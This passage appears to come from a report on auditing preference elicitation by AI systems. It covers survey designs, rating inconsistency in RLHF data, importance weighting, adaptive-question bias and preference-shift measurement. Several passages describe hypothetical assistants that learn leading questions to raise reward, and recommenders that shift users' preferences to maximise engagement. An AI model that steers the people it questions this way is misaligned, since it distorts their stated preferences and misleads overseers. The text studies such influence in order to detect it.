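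People may also react to the answer format. For example, some tend to pick high points on an 11-point scale whatever the subject. Survey researchers call such a consistent reaction a method effect. The multitrait-multimethod design separates it from random error by asking about several subjects (traits) in several formats (methods). A typical version asks how satisfied people are with the economy, the government and democracy, each on three different scales.

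Suppose all the formats work equally well, and people's reactions to one are unrelated to their reactions to another. Here are some invented correlations between answers:

| Subject | Format | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 0.72 |
| Different | Same | 0.44 |
| Different | Different | 0.36 |

Answers on different subjects correlate at 0.44 when they share a format and at 0.36 when they don't, so the format accounts for 8% of the variation in answers. Answers on the same subject still correlate at 0.72 when the format changes, so 72% reflects what people think about the subject. The remaining 20% is random error. A retest in the same format would have shown a correlation of 0.80, which combines the 8% from the format with the 72% from people's opinions.

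Everyone has to answer nearly the same question three times, and *Split-Ballot Multitrait–Multimethod Designs*, a textbook chapter, warns that people get bored or remember what they said. It suggests that 25 minutes of similar questions is a long enough gap before a second answer, but this doesn't solve the problem of the third. Willem Saris, Albert Satorra and Germà Coenders proposed a solution in 2004. Researchers randomly divide people into groups and give each group only two of the formats (European Social Survey, 2023). With three groups, the first can get formats 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3, so every pair of formats is used.

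A reduced version uses two groups and leaves out one of the pairs. *Rank Deficiencies in a Latent Variable Model* (2019) examines why this version can fail to produce estimates even when its assumptions are correct. The remaining correlations may not be enough to determine every quantity in the model. The European Social Survey moved to the full three-group design after a pilot study. SOEP's *Separating Systematic Measurement Error Components Using MTMM in Longitudinal Studies* extends the approach to 56 random groups answering questions about immigration, to distinguish method effects and random error from the habits of giving socially acceptable answers and favouring the first option.

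An auditor could treat three AI assistants as three methods and have each person talk to two of them about the same set of subjects. The correlations would then show whether some people's records lean a certain way whenever a particular assistant asks. Adding the same amount to everybody's score leaves correlations unchanged, so the auditor would need to compare the groups' average records to detect an assistant that did this. Carry-over is likely to be worse than in a questionnaire, since a conversation about installers gives people more to remember than a single item does.

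### Answers without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people who change their answers never had an opinion. He thought they replied to be cooperative and chose more or less at random. Researchers call such replies non-attitudes. Constructed preferences, by contrast, draw on considerations that matter to the person.

The number of changed answers isn't enough to determine how common non-attitudes are. About 23% of people will change their answer if 46% guess and the rest are perfectly steady, but also if everyone has a real leaning and follows it 87% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). Asking a third time doesn't help, because the expected number of further changes is the same in both cases. Four independent answers can distinguish them, because about 17% of people would split two against two in the first case and about 8% in the second.

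Later work has mostly contradicted Converse. Hill and Kriesi (2001) extended the model to include people who change their minds permanently and concluded that the unstable group was not simply answering at random. Jenke and King told people that one candidate had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing that candidate gives the best chance of being right, but 45% didn't always do so. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half the sample didn't follow any fixed rule. Jenke and King conclude that randomness is part of how people decide, even when they know which answer is better for them.

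The experiments are less conclusive about repeated surveys, because people can deliberately spread four consecutive votes as insurance but can't do so if they have forgotten the question. The experiments do show that inconsistency alone is poor evidence that a person has no preference. An audit can compare answers with a same-wording baseline whether or not people have a preference. Even people who guess can be influenced if a wording turns a 50–50 guess into a 70–30 one.

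### Ratings used to train AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. They searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated two similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

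Neither figure is an estimate of influence. The researchers used software to match pairs with similar text, and nobody had randomly assigned the wordings. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply. In the others, people may have given different scores because they were judging different replies. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool, it is about 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs.

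The researchers looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all identical, including the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view. One person gave scores of 89 and 15 to a correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache, and the researchers counted this as a non-attitude. They counted scores of 87 and 54 for a cautious reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

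The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They relied partly on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so this result is less informative than it sounds. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently. They also selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the sample doesn't show how often people rate an identical exchange inconsistently, which is the baseline an auditor would want.

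PluriHarms comes closer to a test of wording, but it has only seven pairs of requests. For four of them, the researchers expected one request to be rated as more harmful than the other, and these four produced more than half of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings. The other three pairs, which are the relevant ones, produced 281 comparisons. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms.

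That 16.7% corresponds to the 32% in the invented example, but it has no baseline because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. If 15% of people would have moved more than 30 points on an identical request, the wording hardly mattered. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the decisions are debatable. In one "equivalent" pair, the first question is which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the second is where the company's chief executive went to college. Both are harmless, but they are different questions. The reactor pair is the best evidence of a wording effect because its average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7.

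Filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. But this analysis measured consistency differently, dividing the spread of a person's ratings across different requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the spread expected if requests had been grouped at random. A person who rates every request in a theme 100 will therefore look more consistent than one who separates mild requests from severe ones. This could help explain why the "consistent" half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, so some of the change probably comes from altering who is on the panel.

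One objection is that developers don't need to diagnose these failures, because a richer statistical model can account for the noise by giving each rater and each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but reply that different failures need different treatment. A random rating of "Hello" contains no information about values, while a rating that depends on framing is informative as long as the framing stays fixed. They add that the errors are not symmetric, since inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. This second argument depends on the doubtful measure of consistency. The first is stronger, though a model could in principle include several kinds of answer. A single rating from each person would not be enough to tell them apart.

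Collecting the data need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example of a 10,000-rating project, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to measure individual consistency. But with 20 repeats and a true rate of change of 20%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the measure can identify only very erratic raters. Pooling the repeats would give a much more precise baseline for the whole project. To test for influence, the developer would also need to reword some of the repeated items, chosen at random.

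### When consistent answers mislead

People can answer consistently without answering the question the auditor had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating whether a reply is "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may give the same ratings when asked again. A developer who treats their disagreement as a difference in values may try to accommodate both sets of values when the two people only needed a clearer question. Auditors can detect this problem by interviewing people about how they understood the word, or by checking statistically for items that work differently in different groups.

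A wording can also bias both answers equally. Jenke and King point out that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion could greatly increase opposition, but they would not expect people to be less consistent if the word appeared both times. They compared four questions from a major American election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed how often people contradicted themselves. Consistency is therefore a poor way to choose between wordings.

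The effect of the first interview is harder to detect. Suppose a buyer has no strong view on whether to fit a lock themselves. An assistant asks about saving the installer's fee, and the buyer decides to fit it. A week later, a neutral questionnaire gets the same answer. The auditor sees a stable preference, but the first conversation may have created it. Further interviews don't solve this. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* uses repeated surveys to separate changes that persist from those that don't, but if the preference changed during the first interview, there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

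Randomizing which wording buyers see first would reveal a lasting effect of the fee question, but not an effect that both the fee question and the plain question have, such as making buyers think about cost. To detect a shared effect, the auditor needs a separate group that answers only the neutral questionnaire.

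## Estimating what another policy would have recorded

Every design so far requires the auditor to question people. But sometimes an auditor has only the log of a system that has already questioned thousands of people, and wants to know what a neutral questionnaire would have recorded from them. If the system chose its questions partly at random, the auditor can estimate this from the log without a new experiment. The counterfactual agent that Armstrong and colleagues propose needs a similar estimate before it can pursue what its default policy would have found.

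### Reweighting the log

Let q be the policy that produced the log and p the policy the auditor wants to know about. The probability of a transcript h is a product of two kinds of factor: the chance that the policy asks each question, given the conversation so far, and the chance that the person gives each answer, given the question and everything before it. Only the first kind depends on the policy, because a buyer who has seen the same questions in the same order should respond the same way whichever policy chose them. If the auditor divides the transcript's probability under p by its probability under q, the answers cancel, which leaves the weight

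w(h) = product over all turns of p(question | conversation so far) / q(question | conversation so far).

With n transcripts in the log, and R(h) as the record that results from transcript h,

average record under p ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(h) × R(h).

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It doesn't require a theory of how people answer, but the auditor must know the probability with which the system chose each question, and the system must have had some chance of asking every question that p would ask, at the point where p would ask it.

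Suppose the lock assistant asks the plain question 20% of the time and the question about the installer's fee otherwise. The auditor wants to know what the assistant would have recorded if it had asked only the plain question. Each answer to the plain question gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each answer to the fee question gets zero. If 200 of 1,000 buyers got the plain question and 90 of those 200 chose self-fitting, the estimate is 90 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 45%, the same as the simple average among the 200.

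The weights start to matter when the assistant asks some buyers the plain question more often than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 buyers have mentioned a tight budget, and the assistant asks the plain question of 10% of them and 30% of the others. If everyone were asked it, 60% of the budget buyers and 30% of the others would choose self-fitting, so the true average is 45%. The log contains answers to the plain question from 50 budget buyers, 30 of whom chose self-fitting, and from 150 others, 45 of whom did. The simple average is 75 ÷ 200 = 37.5%, which is too low because budget buyers rarely got the plain question. Weighting the budget buyers' answers by 10 and the others' by 3⅓ gives the correct average, (30 × 10 + 45 × 3⅓) ÷ 1,000 = 45%.

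Long conversations are much harder. If the system picks the neutral wording 20% of the time at each turn, few transcripts are neutral throughout.

| Turns | Share of transcripts neutral throughout | Weight of each | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 | 3.2 |

With five turns, the estimate depends on about three people. If five such transcripts turned up by chance and all recorded self-fitting, the formula would give a share of 5 × 3,125 ÷ 10,000 = 156%. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate at or below 100%, but it would still be based on five people.

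The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the log by evaluating a policy closer to the one that produced it. If p uses the neutral wording half the time, each neutral turn contributes a factor of 2.5 and each leading turn a factor of 0.625, so every transcript has a nonzero weight. The average squared weight is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625 for one turn and 9.3 for five, so 10,000 transcripts are about as informative as 1,070 from an experiment with p itself. Recording one preference per turn also improves precision, because an entry made at the second turn needs only the first two factors.

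A developer who expects an audit can avoid most of the problem by randomizing the wording by person instead of by turn. If 20% of people get neutral wording from start to finish, 10,000 transcripts include about 2,000 that are neutral throughout. But such a log contains no mixed conversations, so an auditor can't use it to estimate what a policy that switches between wordings would have recorded.

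### When the log was not randomized

If a system always asks the question it rates highest, the auditor has nothing to reweight. For example, if it asks every budget buyer about the fee, the probability of asking them the plain question is zero, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The auditor could extrapolate from the other buyers, but in the example they choose self-fitting only half as often as budget buyers do.

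Randomness doesn't help if the auditor has the wrong probabilities. Suppose the assistant infers who has a tight budget from browsing data that isn't in the log. The auditor sees that 200 of 1,000 buyers got the plain question, gives each of them a weight of 5, and estimates 37.5% instead of the correct 45%. Nothing in the log would reveal the mistake, and a larger log would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The safest course is for the system to record the probability of each question at the time it asks the question.

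A language model asking the questions may rarely word one the same way twice. The auditor can sort questions into types, such as neutral and leading, then rerun the same version of the model many times from the same point in a conversation and count how often each type appears. This works only if questions of the same type have about the same effect no matter which policy writes them.

### When the choice of questions biases the record

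Even a correct estimate of the record under p doesn't show that the questions changed anyone's answers. If the record is a score inferred by a program, the choice of questions can shift the score without changing how anyone would answer. This is still influence, but it calls for a different remedy. Using the same inference rule under both policies doesn't always remove it.

The clearest evidence comes from conjoint analysis, a market-research method in which people compare products described by their features and an analyst estimates how much each feature is worth to them. In the adaptive version, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose pairs of products that the person should like about equally. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that choosing questions this way biases the estimates.

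They prove it for a product with two features, and an example with invented numbers shows how it happens. Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 20 points to a person and a pocket is worth 10. The first question asks how much more the person likes a bag with only the handle than a bag with only the pocket. The true difference is 10, but suppose the person's answer is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The program then asks directly about whichever feature now seems less valuable, and the person answers correctly.

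If the first answer is 30, the program asks about the pocket, gets the answer 10, and calculates that the handle is worth 10 + 30 = 40. If the first answer is −10, it asks about the handle, gets the answer 20, and calculates that the pocket is worth 20 + 10 = 30. On average, it records (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for the handle and (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for the pocket. Both are 10 points too high, which matters more for the pocket because its true value is smaller. If the program had always asked about the pocket second, it would have recorded the true values, 10 for the pocket and an average of (40 + 0)/2 = 20 for the handle. The person's values and tendency to make errors are the same under both policies.

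The general cause is known in auction theory as the winner's curse. A program that selects the pair with the smallest estimated difference will tend to pick pairs whose difference it has underestimated, so the answers come out larger than estimated. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with identical values for ten features and had a commercial program ask each of them 20 such questions. A feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8 on average, and one worth 100 at 111.6. When the researchers kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias was no longer significant. They also found that the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions, and they warn that it could look like a change in people's values. An auditor tracking a person's record through a conversation could easily mistake this growth for influence on the person.

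Hauser and Toubia also report data from real people, of whom 88 answered fixed questions about laptop bags and 80 answered adaptive ones. The estimated values averaged 42% higher with the adaptive questions. Buyers appeared willing to pay $27.91 for a handle under the adaptive questions and $15.54 under the fixed ones, so a manufacturer charging $20 for a handle would have reached opposite conclusions about whether buyers would pay for it.

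In simulations, the bias from question selection was about 12–18%, well short of 42%. The groups were small, so chance could account for some of the rest. People may also have stretched their answers to fill the rating scale when the program kept offering them nearly equal products, as other researchers had proposed. Stretching would change the answers themselves, but these data aren't enough to determine how much of the gap it explains.

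### The dispute over adaptive questions

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that the problem disappears once the data have been collected, provided that the analyst uses the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible set of values. A plainer version of their argument is in the conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software (2008), which sells the adaptive program.

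As in importance weighting, the probability of the data is a product of factors for the questions and factors for the answers. The program chooses each question using only the earlier answers, so once those answers are known, the question factors don't depend on what the person values. The analyst can therefore drop them in a likelihood analysis, which finds the values that make the data most likely. Importance weighting instead keeps the question factors and cancels the answer factors. The argument fails if the analyst discards any answers that helped to choose later questions.

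Liu, Otter and Allenby acknowledge the bias and give an example of it. A person values two features at 1 and 2, and the third of three questions depends on the first two answers. Over many simulated surveys, the estimates averaged 1.198 and 2.406. With the normally distributed errors they assume, the maximum-likelihood estimates equal the least-squares estimates that show the bias, so both sides could report identical numbers from a given survey. They disagree about how to judge those numbers. Hauser and Toubia assume that a good method should be right on average over imagined repetitions of the survey, while Liu, Otter and Allenby take the Bayesian position that only the data actually collected should count.

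Whichever side is right, averages matter for an audit because an auditor who compares arms averages over many people. If 1,000 people with the same values took the three-question survey and a program estimated each person's values separately, the average record for the first feature would be about 1.2 instead of 1. The auditor would find a 20% gap even though nobody's answers had changed. A single regression on all 3,000 answers would give estimates close to the true values, because the error in each answer is unrelated to the question that prompted it.

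But people don't all have the same values, and when their values differ, the single regression fails too. When Hauser and Toubia gave their simulated people different values and ran one regression on everyone's answers, the estimates were 41% lower than with fixed questions. In their two-feature case, the second question is about whichever feature the person values less, so most of the direct evidence about a feature comes from people who care little for it.

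In *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) show that a model that lets values vary from person to person and includes every answer converges on the true values as the sample grows, even when later questions depend on earlier answers, provided that the first questions don't depend on the person. They simulated 10,000 people choosing among monthly transport plans, for whom access to public transport was worth $100 a month on average. The first two menus were random, and later ones showed the plans that each person seemed most likely to choose. Using the first three menus, they estimated the value at $96. Using only the third, they got $191. This error shrank as they added later menus to the third, and almost disappeared when they used all 14 personalized menus, though some of the other estimates were still off.

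To help separate the two effects, an auditor can fit this kind of model to all the answers in an adaptive arm and, separately, to all the answers in an arm with fixed questions. The selection of questions should then no longer make the estimates differ, so any remaining gap points to a change in how people answered. But Danaf and colleagues assume that preferences stay stable and that the model describes people's choices correctly. If early questions change later answers, the model is wrong for the adaptive arm, and the gap may not accurately measure the size of the influence.

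Adaptive questioning doesn't always cause a noticeable bias. Hauser and Toubia report a bias of at most 1% for another adaptive method, which aims each question at whatever the program is least certain about. An auditor should therefore run the system's own selection rule on simulated people whose answers the questions can't affect, and measure any gap that appears.

### Adaptive and random questions for the same people

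Developers usually judge adaptive questions by whether they lead to better recommendations. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to imagine choosing a hospital's rules for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 possible policies differed in ways such as the life-years saved and the chance that patients of various ages would get a bed.

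Each of the 193 people in the analysis compared ten pairs of policies that an algorithm chose in response to their answers, and ten pairs chosen at random. About half started with the adaptive questions and the rest with the random ones, and everyone solved three short puzzles in between. The researchers then used each set of answers to work out the best policy for that person, and asked the person to choose between the two policies.

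Of the 155 people who expressed a preference, 94 (61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 68%) chose the policy based on the adaptive questions, and 61 chose the one based on the random questions. The adaptive questions evidently produced recommendations that people preferred. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, had used a similar design with more than 2,200 wine consumers. Each consumer completed two sets of questions, and the study compared the methods by how well they predicted people's choices.

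Neither comparison tests for influence. In the hospital study, the adaptive questions may have revealed what people already wanted, or they may have drawn attention to certain trade-offs and so made the matching recommendation more appealing. Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had the adaptive questions first and those who had them second (p = 0.43). With fewer than 100 people in each order, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. Everyone also answered both sets before making the final choice, so an effect that lasted through the puzzles and the second set would have been present in both groups.

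The study could have tested for influence by adding one question right after the first set, asking everyone to compare the same pair of policies. The researchers could then have checked whether people who had just answered adaptive questions chose differently from those who had answered random ones.

The random questions are a poor log for importance weighting, even though every pair of policies could come up. There are 300 possible pairs, so the chance that random selection matches even the first two questions of a given adaptive sequence is about 1 in 90,000. For a question-selection policy this different from the one that produced the log, an auditor needs a model of how people would have responded.

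### A learned model of how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to build such a model in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict, before a new recommender was deployed, how it would change its users' preferences.

Their method starts from a log of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. A neural network takes a user's history and produces a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. An assumed choice model then uses these preferences to predict the user's next choice. In this model, the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with how well it fits the user's preferences. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. Nobody observes the preferences directly, so what the network learns about them depends on the choice model.

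To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items for a user in the log, draw a choice from the model's predictions, add that choice to the user's history and repeat. Doing this for many users shows where the new recommender would lead the population. An audit of elicitation would use questions in place of items and answers in place of choices.

The prediction needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that shows random items, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender, and call the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts. This is one of the disputed baselines described earlier, and in their simulation the random recommender also moved people's preferences. Let x be the item a user chooses at a given step under the new recommender, u the preferences the user has by then, and v the preferences the same user would have had with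 random items. The distance between the two courses of events is

Σ over all steps of the expected value of (x · u − x · v),

where x · u is how much the user values the item by preferences u. A large distance means that users enjoy what they are choosing but would have valued it much less if the recommender hadn't changed them. The measure ignores any change in preferences that doesn't affect the value of the chosen items, so a distance of zero doesn't prove that preferences stayed the same.

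The experiments used only simulated users. The researchers took their rule for how preferences change from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. The log contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could compare the learned model's estimates with the truth.

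A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement collected 7.49 points of engagement per user. Those users' choices were worth −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have had with random items, a distance of 8.58. For a recommender that looked only one step ahead, the distance was 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70. The researchers then trained a long-run recommender with a penalized objective that also gave credit for choices users would have valued by their starting preferences and by their "natural" ones. This reduced the distance to 0.71, but engagement fell 30% to 5.28, a loss they describe as slight.

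Those figures use the true rules of the simulation. An auditor would have only the learned model, and its estimates are less reassuring.

| Long-run recommender | True distance | Distance according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on the simulated users, with penalty | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 8.23 | 5.01 |
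| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 1.05 | 1.37 |

In both pairs, the learned model correctly identifies the recommender that changes people more, which is useful for choosing between them. But it estimates the first distance as 3.53 instead of 8.58, so an auditor relying on it would miss more than half of the effect. One likely reason is that the recommender led users to preferences that were rare in the log, so the network had little data to learn from. Importance weighting fails visibly in this situation because the weights become enormous or undefined, whereas a learned model still produces a figure, which may not look unusual.

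The assumed choice model is another weakness. Carroll and colleagues found that the network estimated preferences nearly as well when they gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. They also found that a worse choice model predicted users' choices less accurately, and an auditor could check this accuracy on real data. But the auditor can't always use that check to distinguish a changed preference from a changed way of answering. A choice model that treats all wordings alike and one that accounts for the effect of leading questions could predict a buyer's answers equally well, yet lead the network to infer different preferences. Everitt and colleagues raised this difficulty about questioners.

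### Simulated respondents and real answers

An auditor could also use a language model as a simulated respondent, giving it a description of a buyer, or the buyer's transcript up to some point, and having it answer the questions that the other policy would have asked. A simulated buyer can answer the plain question and then, with its memory cleared, the question about the fee, so the auditor sees both potential answers without the first affecting the second.

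This method shows the auditor how wording affects the language model, which is useful only if people respond similarly. Reproducing Rugg's result on "forbid" and "allow" would be weak evidence of that, since the model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment. A better test would compare the model's predicted gaps between wordings with the real gaps in unpublished split-ballot experiments. A model could predict the average answer to each question well and still miss how answers change with the wording, so testing averages is not enough. The test should also cover the kind of questioner under audit, because a model that responds realistically to a printed questionnaire may not do so in a long conversation.

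Real answers can correct the model's mistakes if the log contains some from randomly chosen people. Let m be the model's prediction of what a person would have said under policy p. The estimate is then

average of m over everyone + average of w × (R − m) over everyone,

where w is the importance weight and R the actual record. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of 1,000 buyers would choose self-fitting if they got the plain question. Of the 200 buyers who really did get it, chosen at random, the model predicted that 100 would choose self-fitting, but only 90 did. Each of these buyers has a weight of 5, so the correction is 5 × (90 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = −5 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 45%.

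If the weights are right and the model didn't learn from these same answers, the estimate is correct on average even if the model is poor. A good model makes the estimate more precise. If its predictions explain half of the variation in people's answers, the 200 real answers give about the same precision as 333 would without the model. A model that explains none of the variation doesn't improve precision and can reduce it.

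Like importance weighting, this method requires that some real people have answered the questions policy p would ask. With five turns and neutral wording 20% of the time, only about three of 10,000 transcripts would contain answers that could correct the model's prediction for a fully neutral conversation. If the log contains no such transcripts, the auditor can't check the prediction against real answers.

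## Audits of deployed systems that keep learning

In the audits described so far, each policy stayed the same throughout. A deployed assistant may retrain every night on the day's conversations, so buyers in the last week of an audit get questions from a different policy than buyers in the first week. If the developer freezes both assistants during the study, the ordinary designs work for those two versions. But the auditor then can't observe what the assistant would have learned to do with further training, which is often what an auditor of an adaptive system wants to know.

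### When one arm trains the other

Companies that test recommender systems already have this problem, because they commonly assign users at random to two algorithms and train both on everybody's clicks. Each algorithm's results then depend partly on data that the other produced. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

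Their model of the problem also applies to questioning. Suppose two hypothetical lock assistants both start out recording 45% of buyers as wanting to fit the lock themselves. The bold one tries many wordings and finds that asking about the installer's fee earns more reward, while the cautious one rarely departs from the plain question. If the bold assistant questioned every buyer and trained on those conversations, its figure would rise by 12 percentage points. The cautious assistant's would rise by only 2 if it did the same. Training on a full set of the other assistant's logs would add 10 points to the cautious assistant's figure and 4 to the bold one's. When the auditor splits buyers evenly between the two, each set of logs has half its full effect.

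| Set-up | Bold assistant | Cautious assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant questions everyone | 45 + 12 = 57% | 45 + 2 = 47% | 10 points |
| Even split, both train on all the logs | 45 + 6 + 2 = 53% | 45 + 5 + 1 = 51% | 2 points |
| Even split, each trains on its own logs | 45 + 6 = 51% | 45 + 1 = 46% | 5 points |

The auditor wants to measure the 10-point gap in the first row. With shared logs, most of the gap disappears because the cautious assistant learns the fee question from the bold one. Separate copies prevent that, but each copy learns from half as many conversations, so the measured gap is still too small. In this model, the effect of training is proportional to the amount of data. If an assistant instead learns most of what it needs from its first few thousand conversations, separate copies will give a gap much closer to 10 points.

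Brennan and colleagues tested several remedies in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, released ten at a time. They compared pairs of algorithms, including one that knew every user's tastes and one that recommended items at random. Shared data usually biased the results, and in the worst cases it made an algorithm's success rate look nearly ten times higher than it was. Separate training data reduced the bias, and so did assigning whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. Clustering reduced it less and gave less precise estimates, but unlike separate training data, it didn't introduce a new error by leaving each algorithm with too little data.

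They also found signs of contamination in a large commercial recommender. The company had randomly chosen some countries where it would show people more recently published content. In the other countries, engagement with new content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries, presumably because the algorithm had learned from the shared training data which new content to recommend. But the overlap wasn't randomized, and engagement in countries with similar tastes might have moved together anyway. The researchers say this analysis isn't fully rigorous.

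Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that contamination can even reverse a comparison between some simple learning algorithms. A "greedy" algorithm always picks whatever has worked best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option after a few unlucky trials, and its expected losses grow in proportion to the time it runs. If it shares data with an algorithm that keeps experimenting, its losses stay below a fixed limit, because it learns from the experiments without bearing the losses they cause. The greedy algorithm then looks better than the other one, although it performs worse when each runs alone. If the worse algorithm is instead one that experiments too much, the comparison still identifies the better algorithm.

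These proofs concern reward, but the same could happen to a measure of influence. A greedy assistant that gets stuck on the plain question records 45% for self-fitting. Another assistant asks 90% of buyers about the fee and the rest the plain question, and records 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5%. If they share logs, the greedy assistant finds out about the fee question, asks it of everyone, and records 60%, so it now appears to be the more influential of the two. Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign for companies that introduce an algorithm gradually. If overall results get worse as the apparently better algorithm gets more users, the comparison has probably ranked the two algorithms in the wrong order.

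### Keeping the copies apart

The surest protection is to give each arm its own copy of the learner and its own training data. This costs more to run, and a copy that serves 1% of users learns far less than one that serves the other 99%. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the company compares two arms of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. Both copies then have the same amount of data, although having less of it may degrade one copy more than the other.

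If both copies start as duplicates of the deployed assistant, anything it has already learned about leading questions will be in both arms and will cancel out of the comparison. To detect that influence, the auditor needs an arm without it, such as a fixed questionnaire or a copy trained from scratch on neutral conversations. A fixed questionnaire also learns nothing from the other arm, but to serve as a held-out reference, its answers must be kept out of the learner's training too.

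*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a method for cases where separate copies would be too expensive. The arms share data, but a model estimates how likely each data point was to come from each arm, and each algorithm gives more weight to data that its own arm would probably have produced. In Si's simulations, this reduced both bias and random error compared with other methods. The method is hard to apply to free conversation because the auditor would have to estimate how likely each assistant was to produce a given exchange.

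Auditors could also switch all users back and forth between the two systems. But a buyer might hear about installers' fees from one assistant and answer the other a week later, and demand for locks may change between periods. Auditors would also have to undo the learner's updates from the previous period.

An auditor who suspects contamination can measure it. *BAFF* (2026) describes one such test in a live system that bids for advertising space. For two days a reference model handled all the traffic, until its training data contained only its own logs. Two models then ran side by side for two days to produce the usual mixture of logs. Finally, five frozen models each handled 20% of the traffic for three days. An audit could similarly compare a frozen assistant trained on its own conversations with one trained on the mixture. The difference between their records would estimate the effect of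 mixing, though a few days may be too short for a questioner that learns slowly.

### Control groups on Twitter and X

In 2016 Twitter began using machine learning to choose and order the posts in people's feeds. It kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts by the time of their analysis, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

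The researchers measured how many people in each group saw posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means a party's posts reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice the share of the group with the personalized feed. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had a significant advantage in every country except Germany.

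Yet when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, it ranged from below 0% to 400% and had no significant association with party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees, so it depends on how much the politicians' audiences overlap. An auditor who hadn't chosen between the two measures in advance could have reported either conclusion.

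The control group stayed on the old feed for years, but its members still saw posts that others had shared after finding them in a personalized feed. This probably made the two groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures understate the effect.

The Twitter experiment shows which posts the algorithm put in front of people, but not how it affected their preferences. Although a feed isn't an interview, it also records preferences. The system treats clicks, replies and time spent as evidence of what a user wants, and it chooses the posts that the user can respond to. In an elicitation audit, the posts would be the questions and the user's responses would be the answers. The study compared the questions under two policies but not the answers.

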